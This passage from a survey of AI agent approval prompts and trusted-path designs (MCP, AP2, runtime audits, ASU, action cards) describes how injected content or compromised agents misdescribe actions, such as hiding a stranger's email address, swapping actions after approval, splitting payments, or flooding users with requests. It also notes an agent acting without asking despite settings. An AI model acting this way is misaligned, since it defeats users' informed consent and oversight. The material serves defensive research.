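| Gemini in Chrome, side panel | Unclear | Chrome | By confirming or taking over | Probably not, since the agent works inside web pages |
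| Claude Code, messaging app | The preview comes from the call; the model probably writes the description | The messaging app | Yes or no, with a code | The relay runs on the agent's computer |
| Codex, paired phone | Unclear | The ChatGPT app | In the app | Unclear, but the prompt is on a separate device |
| Windows agent preview | Windows | Windows | Always, each time or never | Probably not, since the agent has a separate session |

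The last column assumes that the agent uses only the tools its maker describes. It does not account for malicious software on the same computer, and only Windows has the operating system draw the prompt.

### What two protocols require

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is the program that provides a tool and a client is the application the user runs. A server sometimes needs to ask the user something, which is called elicitation. The November 2025 specification has two ways of doing this.

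In form mode, the server sends a message and a list of fields. The client draws the form, and the user can accept, decline or cancel. The answers pass through the client, so servers must not use this mode for passwords or other secrets. In URL mode, the server sends a web address. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. It must also open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from seeing the page or what the user types. Accepting means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the user makes the actual decision on the server's site.

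Kodathala and colleagues tested form mode in MCP's Python software and found that it passed on whatever the server wrote. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to another account, produced identical forms, and both went through after the user answered "accept". They acknowledge that the specification directs sensitive matters to URL mode, so the weakness is in form mode and in clients that display it without further checks.

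URL mode keeps the agent from rewording the question, but the server writes the page, and a malicious server can put false information on it. URL mode also doesn't help much if the agent controls the browser that opens the page.

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, covers only purchases. The user authorises a purchase by signing a mandate, a digital record that the shop and the payment companies can check. If the user is present, the mandate covers the actual basket and price, and the user approves it on a trusted surface, an interface that the shopping agent doesn't control. If the user will be away, they sign a mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy.

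This combines binding with at least a requirement for faithful display. But the protocol can't create the trusted surface, so a wallet, browser or phone maker has to supply one. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, AP2 resisted three of the five attacks that applied to it and partly resisted the other two. The weaknesses were that different purchases could look alike on a sample confirmation card, and that an agent could split a large payment into smaller ones to stay under a limit.

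### An audit of ten runtimes

Many developers build agents on a runtime, a software library that can pause the agent and wait for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI, AutoGen AgentChat, smolagents, the MCP Python SDK and OpenClaw. They ran a test program against each of the first nine, replacing the AI model with a stand-in so that the model's behaviour wouldn't affect the results. OpenClaw needs a real model to run, so they only read its code. Smolagents had no approval mechanism, while CrewAI and AutoGen had two each, so the results have twelve rows.

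The counts include only what the researchers observed, not the 32 results that came from reading code or documentation. They also leave out whether the agent can reach the approval mechanism, because an approval step that runs inside the agent's own process is within its reach by definition.

To test binding, the researchers checked whether anything other than the approver's own edits could change the action between approval and execution. A runtime passed if neither a program allowed to resume the paused agent nor one able to change the agent's saved state could change the action. They could measure this for eight runtimes.

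| Result | Runtime | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | OpenAI Agents SDK | It refused to resume if the details of the call had changed |
| Pass | AutoGen | It ran exactly the code the user had approved |
| Pass | MCP Python SDK | The server kept the details, so nobody else could change them |
| Partial | Google ADK | It rejected mismatched approvals, but someone able to edit the saved session could change the action |
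| Fail | LangGraph, Agno | They ran whatever details were in the saved state when the agent resumed |
| Fail | Pydantic AI | It ran the details in a message history that the resuming program supplied |
| Fail | CrewAI | A later step could change what an earlier step had approved, which the researchers rated as low severity |

MCP passed the audit because no outsider could change the stored payment. The audit didn't test whether the form had described the payment correctly, so the pass is consistent with MCP's trouble with identical forms.

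A software version can be vulnerable even if a security report doesn't list it as affected. An earlier report listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues found the same substitution in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

Five runtimes would repeat an approved action if someone restored the agent to an earlier state. That would send a duplicate email for the weekly report or, more seriously, make a payment twice.

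The team could measure repeated requests in seven runtimes, and none limited them. In five, a single turn by the model produced 20 pending approvals. A compromised agent could therefore wear the user down on purpose. The researchers also found no runtime that produced a signed record of an approval that an outsider could verify, but they based this on the software's documentation and code, not on a test.

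The audit covers the approval feature as the developer receives it. A careful team can fix several of these problems, for example by letting only a trusted service resume the agent. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so their results shouldn't be applied to those products. They wrote manual test procedures for all three but didn't run them because the products were proprietary, which is an odd reason for Codex, since OpenAI publishes its code.

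### Whether makers treat approval as a security boundary

Microsoft decided long ago that UAC was not a security boundary, and agent makers have begun to take positions on their own prompts. Google's position is the most demanding. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for demonstrations that break the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. Qualifying breaches include injected content that makes the agent take a rogue action without confirmation, or send out private data "without an effective opportunity for user approval". A prompt that appears but misdescribes the action might also count, since the opportunity must be "effective". Google demands more of its engineers than it promises users, whom it warns that Gemini may fail to ask for approval.

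Anthropic and OpenAI rely more on isolation. Anthropic says that a rule to block or ask about a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the agent can run the same program in a form that the rule doesn't recognise. It recommends a sandbox for limits that don't depend on how a command is worded. OpenAI similarly separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask.

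Researchers have shown that approval prompts in deployed coding agents can misdescribe what the user is approving. Weng reports that vendors told of these findings considered them outside their current threat models rather than vulnerabilities to fix. Weng doesn't give their reasons, but there is a reasonable case for this view. An agent that displays a false description is already under hostile influence, and the sandbox exists to limit the damage. Some products also ask whether the user trusts a project before letting the agent work on it freely, and many show the real command along with the summary. A vendor could fairly say that it never promised an accurate summary, and that no summary of a complicated command can be complete.

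The argument that a sandbox makes a misleading description tolerable is weakest for requests to leave the sandbox. Codex asks for approval before it uses the network or writes outside the project, so a user who says yes removes that protection. The main limit on the damage is then the user's understanding of the request.

Makers have fixed some of these display problems. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code cut the preview it sent to phones after about 200 characters, so the user might not see how a long command ended. It now sends up to 3,500 characters of each part of the call, and for anything longer it shows the beginning and the end with a count of what it left out. It also neutralises invisible characters and those that reverse the order of text, and none of these changes requires the user to trust the model's summary.

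## Approval channels outside the agent's reach

In three designs published in 2026, trusted software, rather than the agent, reads the pending action and writes the approval prompt. The aim is a protected approval channel, a way to show and answer prompts that neither the agent nor injected content can reach. All three are prototypes that nobody has yet tested on people. Language models or short programs stood in for human approvers in the experiments, so the results are better evidence of what a prompt reveals than of what a user would notice.

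### A mediator that reads the command

Weng calls the goal consent integrity and sets four conditions for every action with consequences:

1. Trusted software outside the agent, called the mediator, computes the description from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as data leaving the computer, access to stored passwords or permanent deletion, even if someone has disguised the command.
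3. The user reads and answers the prompt over a trusted path that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
4. The approval authorises that action and no other.

The first, third and fourth conditions are familiar from hardware wallets. The second is much harder to meet for agents, because the mediator has to work out what a raw command will do without trusting the agent's explanation, and no software can do that for every command.

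Weng therefore settles for a weaker promise, that the mediator reports every danger it can identify and marks anything it can't classify as "uninspectable". The user may see a prompt stating that the action can't be explained, but the mediator should never present a dangerous action as harmless.

The prototype is about 500 lines of code. It analyses commands, writes the descriptions and binds each approval to a hash of the action. If a command runs a script, the prototype reads the script too. It also tracks where files came from and warns the user before running something the agent has downloaded. In three tests the attacker swapped the action after approval, and the prototype refused to run the replacement each time. Weng presents these tests as a check that the code works, not as a research finding.

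Weng specified the rest of the design but did not build it. The prototype assumes that the agent can act only through the mediator and that a trusted path to the user already exists, so it tests whether software can describe an agent's commands, but not whether the description can reach the user intact. Weng expects the path to be weakest in a terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate device.

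### Missed dangers and needless prompts

Weng tested the analysis on two public collections compiled by other people. The first, which documents ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, yielded 1,330 commands. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as uninspectable and let 133 (10.0%) through without a prompt. The second collection has 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87.0% of these as uninspectable and would have prompted the user for 95.9%.

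Both results depend on a list of trusted programs, which may run without a prompt if the prototype detects nothing dangerous in the command. All 133 missed commands used a program on this list. Most of the ordinary commands (83.4%) were uninspectable only because their program wasn't on it. Adding a file-copying program to the list would spare users a prompt each time they copied a file, but it would also let some harmful uses of that program run without one. Weng concludes that a mediator that inspects only commands can adjust this trade-off but can't eliminate it.

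The label "uninspectable" is also a poor warning. The prototype applied it to 60% of the misuse commands and 87% of the ordinary ones, so it gives users no reason to think a command is more dangerous than usual. Specific warnings were more informative, appearing on 30% of the misuse commands and about 9% of the ordinary ones.

Neither headline figure predicts how the prototype would perform in daily use. The ordinary commands come from 6,503 tools, and the collection counts obscure tools as heavily as ones programmers use every hour. A developer who put a few dozen favourite tools on the list would see far fewer prompts than the 87% figure implies. Of the 133 misses, 85 are less alarming because they only wrote files to temporary folders and similar places.

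However, the 10.0% figure may make the prototype look better than it is. The figure was 15.0% before Weng improved the prototype after seeing which commands it missed, so new kinds of misuse might get past it more often. Weng had turned to other people's collections because an earlier version missed nothing in Weng's own examples but let common misuse through.

### A card above the web page

Web forms are easier to describe than shell commands because they have separate fields for details such as the recipient and amount. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) used these fields to build an approval prompt for an AI browser agent. Unlike Weng, they also built the display for the prompt, placing it in the browser chrome, where web pages cannot draw.

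Suppose a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the "Save draft" button on a malicious page sends 5,000 to a stranger. If the approval prompt were based on the button's label, the user would see a request to save the draft and have no reason to refuse.

With an approval card, trusted code stops the agent before it clicks. The code reads what the form would send, including fields that aren't visible on the page, and compares the recipient and amount with the user's typed instruction. It marks the action as high risk if the instruction leaves out either an outside recipient or an amount that the form would send, or if the requested task shouldn't involve sending anything. The card shows the transfer, recipient and amount, with Deny as the default. If the user approves, the code checks the outgoing request again and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

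That last check is narrower than full binding. Irshad and colleagues say in one place that it covers the recipient and amount, and in another that it also covers the type of action and its destination. Neither version covers a message's text or attachment. If the user approved emailing the weekly report and the page then swapped the attached file, the check as described would still allow the email to be sent.

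The card also protects only against web pages and a misled model. Irshad and colleagues trust the user's computer and the code that operates the browser, so their threat model excludes malicious software that could control the browser's own windows.

### Why the card scored zero

Irshad and colleagues ran four versions of the browser on 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
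|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's own label | 72% | 77% |
| Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card, without telling the model which text came from the page | 0% | 77% |

The approver was a programmed rule, which explains part of the gap. For the page-based prompt, the rule refused only if the label contained one of five words, such as "delete" or "pay", that the user's request didn't. For the card, it refused whenever the card was marked high risk. The 0% therefore means that the software either marked each attack that reached a prompt or stopped it at the final check, so an approver who always obeys the mark is safe. It doesn't measure how often a person would obey the mark.

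In Irshad and colleagues' algorithm, the approver in one version searches for alarming words, while the approver in the other follows advice from the system under test. This contradicts their claim that the same human model approves in both versions and only the evidence differs, which is their reason for calling the comparison fair.

None of the ordinary tasks failed because of a wrong refusal, but each one either sent nothing to an outside party or used a recipient or amount that the user had supplied. People are often less precise. A user who says "email the report to my manager" hasn't typed an address, so the card would probably mark the manager's address as high risk and the programmed approver would reject the email. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the card may wrongly flag a recipient the user only implied.

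The samples are also small. The 293 trials are split across four versions and two kinds of task, so each attack percentage is based on roughly 40 trials. The difference between 78% and 72% is therefore only two or three trials, and an attack with a true success rate of several percent could easily have a measured rate of zero.

Irshad and colleagues say they tested five open-weight models, but one of them is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are not public. Gemini and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b account for 248 of the 293 trials, and one of the Qwen models had only seven. A separate run of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 gave similar results. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 24 in most places but as ten in one, and the ten is probably left over from an earlier pilot.

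More models would add little, because the card reads the form after the model has chosen an action and so works the same way with any model. That is a strength of the design regardless of how the approver behaved. An approver who sees only "Save draft" can't discover the transfer, however careful they are, but the card gives them a chance to notice it.

### A gateway and a phone

Kodathala and colleagues built the most complete of the three designs, which they call ASU, short for Agent Step-Up. It takes the decision off the agent's computer entirely. The weekly email would go through these steps:

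1. The agent sends its call to a gateway, a program on another computer that holds the credentials for the mail account. The agent has no other way to send email.
2. The gateway turns the call into a standard record of the action, including every recipient, the subject and the text, and computes a hash of it. The agent can add an explanation, but this isn't part of the record.
3. The gateway's policy allows the action, refuses it or requires approval. If it needs approval, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
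4. The user opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows a card computed from the stored record.
5. The user approves, and a passkey on the phone signs a challenge computed from the hash, the reference number and a random value.
6. The gateway checks the signature. When the agent comes back with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and sends the stored email.

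The gateway never sends a version supplied by the agent. If the agent resubmits the details and they differ from the stored record, the gateway does not act. This removes the substitution problem that Kodathala and colleagues found in several of the runtimes they audited.

Several rules keep the agent from manipulating the card. The title lists every recipient, so the agent can't bury a blind copy in the details. The card makes invisible characters visible and never puts names chosen by the agent where the gateway's own labels appear. It puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

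The user can also tick "allow similar" to let later emails through without another prompt. The gateway writes this permission itself. The permission can let the text of the emails vary, up to a maximum length, but never the recipients, and it expires after a set time or number of uses.

In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with an approval that covered a whole session instead of one action. The attacks, which included changing the action after approval and reusing an approval, always succeeded against the session approval and never against ASU. The design should guarantee this result, because a signature on one email can't be used to send another.

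### What the proofs take for granted

Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a security protocol over an unlimited number of sessions. They proved that the gateway carries out an action requiring approval only if the user approved that same action, and that each approval works once. The second result needs no special assumptions, but the first depends on three hypotheses:

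- The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the user's own device can register the first passkey.
- The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge the phone is signing.

The researchers removed each hypothesis in turn, and each time Tamarin found an attack. If the second fails, for example, the agent can register its own passkey and approve its own requests. ASU prevents this with a one-time registration link, which the user receives through a channel the agent can't reach.

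The third hypothesis is necessary because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. ASU removes the need to trust the agent's description, but the user still has to trust the gateway's page. If an attacker took control of that page, ASU could fail much as Bybit's approval process did.

The first hypothesis is about people, so no proof can establish it. If the user believes a false explanation and approves a harmful action, the signature on that action is still valid.

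### The blind copy, seen two ways

All 15 language models approved the blind-copy email when shown the agent's description of it. The description correctly gave the file, the subject and the manager's address, and omitted only the stranger's address. All 15 refused the email when shown the trusted card, which listed both addresses in its title, with a note underneath that there were two recipients. The card also included the agent's misleading description, in the untrusted box.

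Each model could also see the user's original request. One approved the description, giving the reason "The action matches the user's request exactly", but refused the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient. It had compared the action with the request both times, but only the card showed the second recipient.

Kodathala and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked a little suspicious. The 15 models, from nine companies, made 6,120 decisions. They refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. The lowest refusal rate for any model with the card was 90%, and the highest without it was 52%.

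Descriptions sometimes helped. The models refused 96% of requests involving a web or email address with a lookalike character, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address. The card did worst, at 88%, when someone had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals resulted from how the experiment was set up. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text, which only the card displayed. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to this text, for example because an email contained a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

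The placeholders can't explain the card's success with harmful actions, because the models would still have refused 92% of those actions even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. But details in real emails could also mislead approvers, since a prompt that shows more gives them more to misunderstand. For example, a reviewer might be suspicious of a tracking link or file format they had never noticed before.

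Some agents already let a model approve actions, including Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with its reviewer agent. For these products, the results support showing the reviewer the exact call. They don't establish that a model can replace a person, because the test used only 34 invented requests and the instructions told each model to refuse anything the user hadn't asked for. Users don't get that reminder when they are approving dozens of prompts a day.

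### When the approver believes the agent

A trusted card works only if the approver uses it. To test this, Kodathala and colleagues used 609 pairs from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Each pair combined an ordinary task with an injected instruction. The agent attempted the injected action while claiming to do what the user had asked. Two programs served as approvers: one compared the details on the screen with the task, and the other relied on the agent's text whenever any was shown.

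| Approver | Agent's description only | Card with the agent's explanation | Card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the details | 54% of attacks succeeded | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The first approver reads everything and makes no comparison errors, so 3% is close to the best possible result. All the attacks in that 3% used actions that the policy allowed without a prompt, such as fetching a web page.

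The trusted card made no difference for the second approver until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. But removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any language model, so the models were evidently using the trusted details.

People probably fall somewhere in between, and the same person may behave differently at the first prompt and the fortieth. The explanation is likely to be the easiest part of the card to read, so a hurried user may read nothing else. For an email, it seems best to leave the explanation out, because the recipients, subject and attachment already show what will happen. The choice is harder for a long shell command, because Weng's results show that trusted software often can't explain the command, and without the agent's explanation many users would have to guess what it does.

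Leaving out trusted details also makes a prompt less effective at stopping attacks. In another test, the agent described its actions truthfully, and the simulated approver sometimes overlooked details. A prompt with only the payee and amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for the full card. A payee and an amount are enough for most payments, but they don't show the user the text of an email.

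### The second device

The phone made no measurable difference in these experiments. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature. The two gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because only ASU offered "allow similar".

A phone could still be useful. None of the attacks tampered with the computer's display or pressed its buttons, so the experiment didn't test the situation in which a phone would help. The researchers acknowledge this and base their case for the phone on the threat model, in which malicious software on the computer could alter a card there or approve it but can't reach a clean phone. The phone's signature also gives other people something to verify later.

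A company that already isolates its agents well might reasonably start with a trusted card on the same computer and add a phone for the riskiest actions. That would be a poor choice for an agent with an unrestricted shell, which, if compromised, could attack the card itself.

The "allow similar" option had mixed effects. One attack involved extending a permission for status emails to a new recipient. With a simulated approver who read the card but sometimes missed details, the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because the gateway would not extend the permission to a new address. With an approver who accepted 30% of cards without reading them, the option raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval now covered several later actions.

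### Asking again until the user says yes

A compromised agent can get approval by asking repeatedly, without deceiving the user. With no limit on requests, the attack always succeeded against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details. ASU allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With limits on, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the settings. Each setting had only 20 trials, and the plausible range for the success rate under the default limits was 39% to 78%.

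The limits don't do better because even a few requests can give an agent a good chance of approval. Suppose an approver overlooks a wrong recipient one time in five, one of the error rates the researchers assumed. An agent that can ask three times before the gateway locks it out gets at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the approver made this mistake only one time in fifty, the probability would fall to about 6%. Limits reduce the number of requests, but the chance that each one is wrongly approved depends on the approver, and nobody has measured that chance for this card.

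Asking for approval less often might make people more attentive. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to say yes with every prompt in a session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway required approval for everything, in 62% when it required approval for nothing, and in 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees. But under that last policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so a company can't use these figures to choose one. They do show that a policy can make its prompts more effective while most of the remaining risk comes from actions that don't trigger a prompt.

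Approval also can't prevent harm done in small steps unless the gateway keeps a running total. An agent that split a large payment into small ones got all of them through when the policy applied to each payment separately. Splitting never succeeded when the policy also limited the total over a period, much as European banks do for small payments.

### Microsoft's toolkit and approval by back channel

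Developers can already get parts of such a channel from existing tools. In April, Microsoft (2026) released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit to enforce rules on agents while they run. In June, the project adopted an approval design called ADR 0030. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the design ties each approval to a hash of the whole action, allows that approval to be used only once and refuses the action if any check fails. Changing the email or adding a recipient after approval would change the hash, so the approval would no longer match. Kodathala and colleagues found ADR 0030 the strongest of the outside designs they tested.

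ADR 0030 leaves the developer to decide how to draw the prompt and whether the user must answer on another device. It also doesn't limit how many requests an agent can make, and the researchers opened 50 at once without difficulty. If a developer combined its careful binding with a narrated prompt in a chat window, the user could validly approve an action that the agent had misdescribed.

The design also doesn't accept a language model's answer in place of a person's required approval. That seems right even though the models did so well with the trusted card. A model can judge whether an email matches the user's request, but not whether the user has since changed their mind.

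Another tool moves the approval prompt to a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard usually known as CIBA. It is meant for situations such as a bank counter or a petrol pump, where a customer uses one device and consents on another. The service sends a request directly to the company that manages the user's login, and that company asks the user for approval, often on a smartphone. If the user agrees, the service receives a token, a piece of data that lets it go ahead. Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* offers this for agents, for example to get the user's final approval before an agent buys a flight.

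This keeps the user's answer away from the agent's computer, but the standard doesn't guarantee that the phone displays the request accurately. The service making the request can supply a short message, typically with a code, to appear on both screens. A matching code shows the user that both screens refer to the same request, but not that the request is described truthfully. If the agent is working in the background, there may be no first screen to compare with the phone.

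Developers can add an extension that carries structured details such as a payee and an amount. Kodathala and colleagues point out that these details still come from the requesting service and that the user's phone doesn't sign them. The prompt can be reliable if ordinary code fills in the details from the pending call. If the agent writes them, the phone displays the agent's own account of the call.

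CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted requests. The login company can refuse to contact the user's phone unless the request includes a secret code that the user knows. This suits a customer at a petrol pump, who can type the code in. An agent that works while the user is away would have to store the code, and anyone who took control of the agent could then use the code to send as many prompts as the login company allowed.

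## Do agent approvals need a trusted path?

The case for a protected approval channel can be written as an argument with five premises:

1. An approval authorises an action only if the person gave it, and gave it to that action.
2. In common setups, the agent or content it has read can shape the prompt or supply the answer.
3. People cannot reliably detect this by looking.
4. A protected approval channel prevents it.
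5. The failures that remain do not cancel the gain.

If all five hold, approvals for consequential actions need such a channel. These are actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, such as sending the weekly report, paying an invoice or deleting a folder. Approvals for other actions, such as renaming a temporary file, can use any kind of prompt.

### Premise 1: approval as a boundary

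Microsoft describes UAC elevations as conveniences, and some agent makers describe their permission rules similarly. If a prompt exists only to keep the user informed, a forged answer does about as much harm as a missed notification, so the prompt doesn't need protection.

Whether that is true depends on what would stop a bad action if the user approved every prompt. A coding agent that edits files in a sandbox, with every version saved, could do little lasting damage. With the weekly email, only the prompt prevents the report from reaching a stranger, so the prompt is a boundary whatever its maker calls it.

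Kodathala and colleagues combine both halves of the premise in one test, under which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. They cite a red-team study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner and had no right to approve it.

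The premise is worded slightly too strictly. An approval can reasonably cover a class of actions, as long as the person saw the limits of that class when giving it. For example, a user who lets the agent email the manager without asking each time has authorised next week's email before seeing it.

### Premise 2: what injected content can reach

Injected content is only text, so it can't open a window, cover a button or press a key. If the mail program draws the approval prompt itself and copies the recipients from the tool call, a hostile line in last week's report can't change what the user sees. On this view, agent makers need a well-made dialog but not a secure desktop like the one in Windows.

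That is correct for the weakest attacker, but not for the others.

| What the attacker controls | Is an ordinary application dialog enough? |
|---|---|
| Only text that the agent reads | Yes, if trusted code fills in the details and decides when to ask, and the agent can't click or type |
| An agent that operates the screen | Only if something outside the agent keeps its clicks and keystrokes away from the dialog |
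| An agent with an unrestricted shell, or malware in the user's account | Usually not on a desktop computer, because the attacker may be able to cover or answer the dialog |
| The operating system | No; the user needs a separate device, and something outside the computer has to hold back the action |

In the third case, even a perfectly protected dialog fails if the agent can read the mail password and send the email without asking. The software that guards the account has to prevent the agent from reading the password.

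Some products don't meet the conditions in the first row. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot sometimes went ahead without asking even when set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail freely, although the chat mode had required approval for such access. These products change quickly, and a draft does little harm. But where a model decides whether to ask, injected content may be able to influence that decision.

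Better models would not remove the problem. Even an agent that never lies and never obeys injected content can be misled if its approval prompt is unprotected. It might find a line in a file asking it to send a copy to an unfamiliar address, and ask the user whether to do so. A stray press of Enter, or another program on the laptop, could then answer yes. The agent would send the copy because it has no way to tell that the user didn't agree. It would have done less harm by ignoring the line.

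### Premise 3: overlooking genuine signs

The studies of fake windows and missing security images can also be used to argue against a trusted path. If people don't look at security indicators, they won't notice the border or dimmed screen of a genuine prompt either, so the protection doesn't seem to help them.

Enforcing where answers come from protects even people who never check whether a prompt is genuine, as it does with a browser's camera prompt. Users' poor recognition of genuine prompts is therefore a good reason for enforcement. It does rule out a simpler design, in which the product marks its genuine prompts with a badge and relies on users to spot the fakes. It also remains a problem for prompts that ask for a password.

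With an agent, the screen may show no sign of an attack. Li and colleagues had 303 people work with compromised agents. Although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. In some scenarios, technical experts were more susceptible than other people because they trusted the agent's way of working and paid less attention to what it produced. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because they made the product look careful. These results concern agents' work in general, not approval prompts in particular, but they give little hope that users will catch a well-written false description.

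### Premise 4: explanation and persuasion

Even a trusted path that works perfectly may display nothing useful. Weng's prototype could not explain most ordinary shell commands, and if a protected window shows only that no explanation is available, the user still has to guess what the command does.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the explanation matters by asking 80 volunteers to judge requests, half of which broke the user's stated rules. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

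| What the display showed | Rule-breaking requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

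Showing the exact call, which is all a faithful display requires, produced less than half of the improvement. The rest came from reminding people of their own rule and showing how earlier steps led to the request. The gain from showing the earlier steps may be due to chance, since its plausible range is from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. People also took twice as long to use the best display as the short one.

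Better explanations also need more trusted code, because software has to track where each file came from to state a combined effect. In a separate test with 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitor raised 107 correct alerts, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. They call such a summary "a new point of trust" and want to test whether people would notice a wrong one. A mistake on a screen that users have learned to rely on might well do more damage than the same mistake in a chat.

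For emails and payments this matters less, because the tool call contains the main facts. For other tasks, developers can give the agent narrow tools instead of a shell. A tool that moves named files to a named folder produces a request that trusted code can describe.

The second difficulty is that an agent can mislead the user before the prompt appears, even when the channel works as designed. Suppose no software can imitate, cover or answer the prompt, and the prompt lists every recipient. The agent has already told the user in the chat that the manager wants the new auditor to have a copy. The user sees a stranger's address in the prompt, takes it for the auditor's and approves.

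Li and colleagues suggest that people are vulnerable to this because, once they have given an agent a task, they mainly want to know whether it is done, whereas they would ask whether an unexpected email is safe.

The channel still makes the deception harder. With a narrated prompt, the agent could leave the stranger out. Now it has to tell a specific lie about an address the user can see, and the manager can contradict it. Trusted software can also add facts the agent can't influence, for example that the user has never written to this address. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that effective warnings interrupt people and take little effort to check. Such a fact may not be enough, because a user who believes there is a new auditor expects a new address.

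Persuasion doesn't strictly refute the fourth premise, since the agent has neither altered the prompt nor answered it. But the user may still be poorly informed, even when the channel guarantees that the approval is genuine.

### Premise 5: approval by habit

The most damaging objection to a trusted path is that if people approve nearly everything, protecting the prompt may only guarantee that a careless approval really came from the user. Considerable evidence supports this objection.

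Anthropic's 97% approval rate covers only users who still get prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line coding agent had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and 62% had at some point turned prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative.

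*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts were accurate and in plain language. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that overreached. For another 44 people, a model filtered the actions first. It referred all seven cases of overreach to them, and they approved 46%.

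Not all of those approvals were mistakes. In the filtered group, 84% agreed to an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, while 30% agreed to a public post saying the user was travelling. The approvals in Anthropic's experiment are harder to excuse, because 86% of its testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The difference may partly reflect how often the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to real life than Yan's seven in 18 or Hossain and colleagues' one in two.

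Suppose an attacker can always fake an approval on an unprotected channel, but must show the user a truthful request on a protected one. Protecting the channel then stops exactly the share of attacks that the user would refuse. That share is 14 in 100 for Anthropic's testers, falling to about 5 in 100 after fifty prompts, and 76 in 100 for volunteers with Hossain and colleagues' best display.

By this reckoning, habit can make the gain very small but can't cancel it or turn it into a loss. It could become a loss if a company dropped other safeguards because its prompt was now secure, or treated every authentic yes as proof that the user had understood. The fifth premise therefore holds only if prompts are rare enough for people to read them. A company that sends forty requests a day through a protected channel will have wasted most of the money it spent on the channel.

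An agent can ask for approval less often by asking about its whole plan. Wang and colleagues describe two examples. ACE, a research design, replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for a review of its plan and later of the finished changes. Users of Anthropic's agent reject plans far more often than single actions. Many of those rejections are probably requests for a better plan and have little to do with danger. A plan is also the agent's own description of what it will do, so approving "send the report to the team" shouldn't authorise any particular list of addresses.

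Automated checkers can further reduce the number of approval prompts. In an Anthropic experiment, the company's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. A checker this good should screen actions before a person sees them, but it can't detect whether the user has changed their mind since giving an instruction, for example, to send a report.

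### Authority from the user's own act

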